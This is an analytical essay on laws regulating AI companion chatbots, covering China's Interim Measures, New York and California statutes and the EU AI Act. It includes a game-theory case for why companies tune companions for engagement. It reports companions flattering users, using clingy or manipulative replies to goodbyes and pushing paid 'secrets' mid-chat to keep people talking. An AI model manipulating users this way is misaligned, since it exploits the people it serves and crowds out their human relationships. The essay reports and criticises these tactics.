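A company that makes its AI companions less absorbing may lose users to rivals that don't, so a law that binds every company could make the change easier. But most laws on AI companions deal with self-harm, deception and children. China's rules also cover adults' relationships with other people, though regulators will find that part hard to enforce.

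### Why one company may not hold back alone

Suppose two companies share 100 users. Each company earns $10 a month per user, or $12 if it tunes for engagement, because its users then stay longer and buy more. If only one company tunes, it also takes 20 users from the other. The table shows one company's monthly revenue.

| | The other company holds back | The other company tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 50 × $10 = $500 | 30 × $10 = $300 |
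| Tune for engagement | 70 × $12 = $840 | 50 × $12 = $600 |

Each company earns more by tuning its companion for engagement, whatever the other does, so both tune and earn $600. If one then stops on its own, it loses half its revenue. If a law makes both stop, each loses only a sixth, but they may still oppose the law because of that loss.

Companies sometimes support limits that apply to all of them. OpenAI backed a 2026 California law on chatbots and minors, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. OpenAI may have wanted rules that also bind its rivals, or hoped to avoid stricter ones.

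Competition can also discourage crude tactics, since De Freitas and colleagues found that clingy goodbyes made people more inclined to quit an app. It is less likely to discourage companies from making a companion just pleasant enough to keep Ruth at home. Ben isn't a customer, so he can't put pressure on the company by switching to a competitor.

Even when a law covers every provider, users may move to the companies that apply it least strictly. New national rules for all providers came into force in China on 15 July 2026. That day, the chatbots Doubao and Qianwen closed the features that let people talk to AI characters. According to Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026), users discussed which apps to move to and how to recreate their characters there, while other companies advertised to attract them. The newspaper didn't count how many people moved.

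### Which part of the problem each law addresses

The table matches the main laws to the three claims in the crowding-out argument: (1) tuning changes an assistant's behaviour, (2) that behaviour reduces human contact, and (3) the lost contact deprives people of relational goods.

| Law | Start | Main provisions | Who is covered | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Notices that the companion isn't human | All users | 2 |
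| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Notices, a self-harm protocol and yearly reports; break reminders for minors | All users, with extra rules for minors | 2 |
| China's Interim Measures | July 2026 | Bans on inducing dependence and on aiming to replace social interaction; reminders; easy exit | All users, with extra rules for minors | 1 and 2 |
| EU AI Act | August 2026 | Notice that a chatbot isn't human | All users | 2 |
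| California's SB 1119 | Audits from July 2027 | Time limits, risk assessments and audits | Minors | 1 and 2 |
| New York's law on minors | January 2027 | Ban on 12 design features | Minors | 1 |

Notices and time limits try to change how people respond to the assistant, while design bans change the assistant itself. None of these laws addresses the third claim by giving people who have lost contact new ways to meet, which would be a job for youth clubs or community centres more than for companion laws.

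New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. Operators must give this notice when a conversation begins, but need to do so only once a day, and must repeat it at least every three hours if the conversation continues. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

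The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), does less for adults than for minors. Operators have to notify adults that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person would mistake it for one. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The law covers any chatbot that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship, unless it serves only purposes such as customer service, so it probably covers ChatGPT as well as Replika.

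From July 2027, California operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. They don't have to report how long users chat or whether users see less of other people, so the reports won't show whether chatbots displace human contact. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) found a similar emphasis in most US proposals that year, which focused on transparency, safety protocols and protecting young people. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires chatbot providers to disclose that their products aren't human, according to IAPP's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*.

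### China's ban on replacing social interaction

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, issued by five government departments on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July. Article 10 forbids providers to make replacing social interaction a goal of their service, according to a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026). Zhang and Cai (2026) report the same ban from the Chinese text in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*. Article 8 bars providers from pandering to users and inducing dependence or addiction in a way that damages their real relationships. Both articles protect adults as well as children.

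However, Article 10 covers only a company's goals. A company that trains on ratings hasn't made it a goal for users to see less of their friends, even if they do. Article 8 covers effects, but a regulator would apparently have to show both that the provider induced dependence and that a relationship suffered. Ruth can stay in with her companion on a Friday without being dependent on it, so neither article clearly protects Ben's evening.

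The Measures also exclude work assistants and question-answering tools that don't offer continuing emotional interaction. In a Huxiu article (2026), the legal commentator Zhang Ying points out that general-purpose chatbots can cause dependence too, and questions whether regulators can draw the line by type of service. The exclusion matters because most people in the UK survey who used AI for companionship or support used general-purpose assistants. The rules would also not cover someone who asks an assistant for a recipe instead of calling her sister.

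Article 19 is easier to enforce because an inspector can test it in minutes. It requires the provider to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbids prolonging the conversation to keep them there. In China, this would outlaw the kind of manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

Companies have other ways to hold attention, though. After a Beijing Daily reporter exchanged more than ten messages with a character on the companion app Xingye, a notice announced a file of new "secrets", which cost about 4 yuan to unlock. Like the companions' messages about having one more thing to say, the notice relied on curiosity, but it appeared in the middle of a chat, where a rule about exits doesn't apply.

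The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, which Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) converts to about $15,000. The limit doubles if someone's life or health suffers. Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie, together earned $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Beijing Daily, so a $15,000 fine equals about five hours of their revenue. Regulators' power to order a provider to stop its service is a much stronger threat.

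Chen Liang, a law school dean quoted by Xinhua (2026), expects the Measures to push companies away from maximising immersion and user loyalty. Yao Rong, a professor of education, is more cautious in Zhong (2026), *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界*. He argues that pop-up reminders and a mode for minors don't by themselves prove that a platform has done its duty, and that one must also ask whether its design keeps users chatting longer.

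Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compared a draft of the Measures with the earlier New York and California laws. In Xin's account, the American laws intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and otherwise let users decide what kind of relationship to have with AI, while China treats these relationships as part of society's wider social ties. This is a fair description of the American laws for adults, but New York has since gone much further for children.

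### Stricter rules for minors

New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans several behaviours that training for approval can encourage. From 1 January 2027, a chatbot may not flatter users under 18, imply that it has a personal relationship with them, or encourage them to isolate themselves. The law covers general-purpose assistants, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that penalties could also include shutting down a chatbot.

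Even this law bans engagement-optimising outputs only when they override the chatbot's safety guardrails. A company could still train its model to prolong conversations with teenagers if it avoids the other banned features.

Some of the bans could also prevent useful help. A chatbot is forbidden to use personal matters that a minor mentioned more than 12 hours earlier, or to bring up the user's feelings without being asked. These rules make a chatbot seem less like a friend, but they could also stop it from asking a shy 16-year-old on Thursday whether he sent the invitation they wrote together on Monday.

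California's SB 1119 relies more on checking products before release. According to CalMatters (2026), it removes SB 243's special duties towards known minors and, from July 2027, requires companies to assess the risks to children and undergo independent audits. Lecher reports that it also sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm. According to a California State Senate press release in April, the bill as then drafted required measures against isolation as well as sycophancy and suicidal thoughts. Audits could show whether a chatbot draws children away from other people, but only if companies have to measure this.

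### Do reminders and time limits work?

New York legislator Alex Bores argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people begin to treat AI as human even though they know they are talking to a machine. Reminding them that it is AI, he says, interrupts the growing attachment.

A notice at the start that the companion is an AI probably matters most to people who would otherwise be fooled, like the participants in Kleinert and colleagues' experiment who took an AI partner for a person. Most companion users already know they are talking to an AI, so they learn nothing new from repeated notices.

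The reminders also come too late for most people. China requires one after every two hours of continuous use and New York after three, but the average user in the year-long Character.AI study chatted for only about half an hour a day, which is too short to trigger one. Even someone who had several half-hour chats spread over a day might not see one.

Companies may also comply only in form. Beijing Daily tested dozens of AI characters and found that the small grey labels marking them as AI often blended into the background. It judged many apps' anti-addiction measures a formality. The test took place just after the rules took effect and didn't measure whether reminders changed how long people chatted.

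Studies of phones and games give a better idea of what limits can do. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 US smartphone users and gave some of them a tool for limiting their own screen time. Those users spent about 16% less time on social media and other tempting apps. For someone who chats with a companion for half an hour a day, a similar cut would free about five minutes.

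Government-imposed limits have a weaker record. In 2019, China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle, Flick and colleagues analysed more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible overall decline in heavy gaming (*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, 2023). Their data didn't identify players' ages, so they could have missed a decline among children. Children can borrow an adult's account, and Beijing Daily warns that they may get around identity checks on companion apps in similar ways.

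Even an effective limit may not bring people together. The Americans who left Facebook spent some of the time they gained watching television alone.

### The case against regulation

The harm is uncertain and appears small on average, and no trial has shown that engagement tuning causes it. A law against such tuning could therefore burden businesses and users without giving anyone more time with other people. There is also reason to be patient, because at least some of the loss seems reversible. People in the American trial saw more of others within two weeks of giving up AI.

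Adults can also reasonably object that how they spend their evenings is their own business. The harm to Ben weakens this objection but doesn't defeat it. People let their friends down in many legal ways, for example by taking a demanding job or spending every weekend on a novel, and few would want a law against that. Rules about what companies do to keep users are easier to justify than rules about how much time adults may spend with a companion.

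Strict rules could hurt isolated people the most. When Doubao and Qianwen closed their AI characters, many users wrote online that they were sorry to lose them. A strict time limit would deprive a housebound man of his main source of conversation, whereas he could dismiss a reminder and keep talking. The Chinese Measures partly account for this, since Article 6 encourages providers to develop companionship for older people and Article 15 requires guidance on using it safely.

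Broad rules may also lead companies to exclude minors. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed a separate California law on addictive social media because it thought the law's definitions were so broad that they would keep everyone under 16 off these platforms. New York's ban on "flattery or sycophancy" could have a similar effect on chatbots if companies decide that serving minors is too risky. In China, the companion app EVE now accepts only adults.

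Age checks affect adults' privacy too. Another Chinese app, MoMood, asks adults for their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number. New York requires companies to offer at least one way to check age that either doesn't need a government identity document or lets the user stay anonymous to the company.

These objections are weakest against rules that stop a companion from obstructing a user who wants to leave, because such rules don't restrict anyone who wants to stay. They are also weak against requirements for better reporting. China already requires large providers to assess how long people use their services. Regulators could also require providers to ask a sample of volunteers how often they see friends and family, and to publish the results. This could help regulators learn whether stricter rules are needed without limiting anyone's use.
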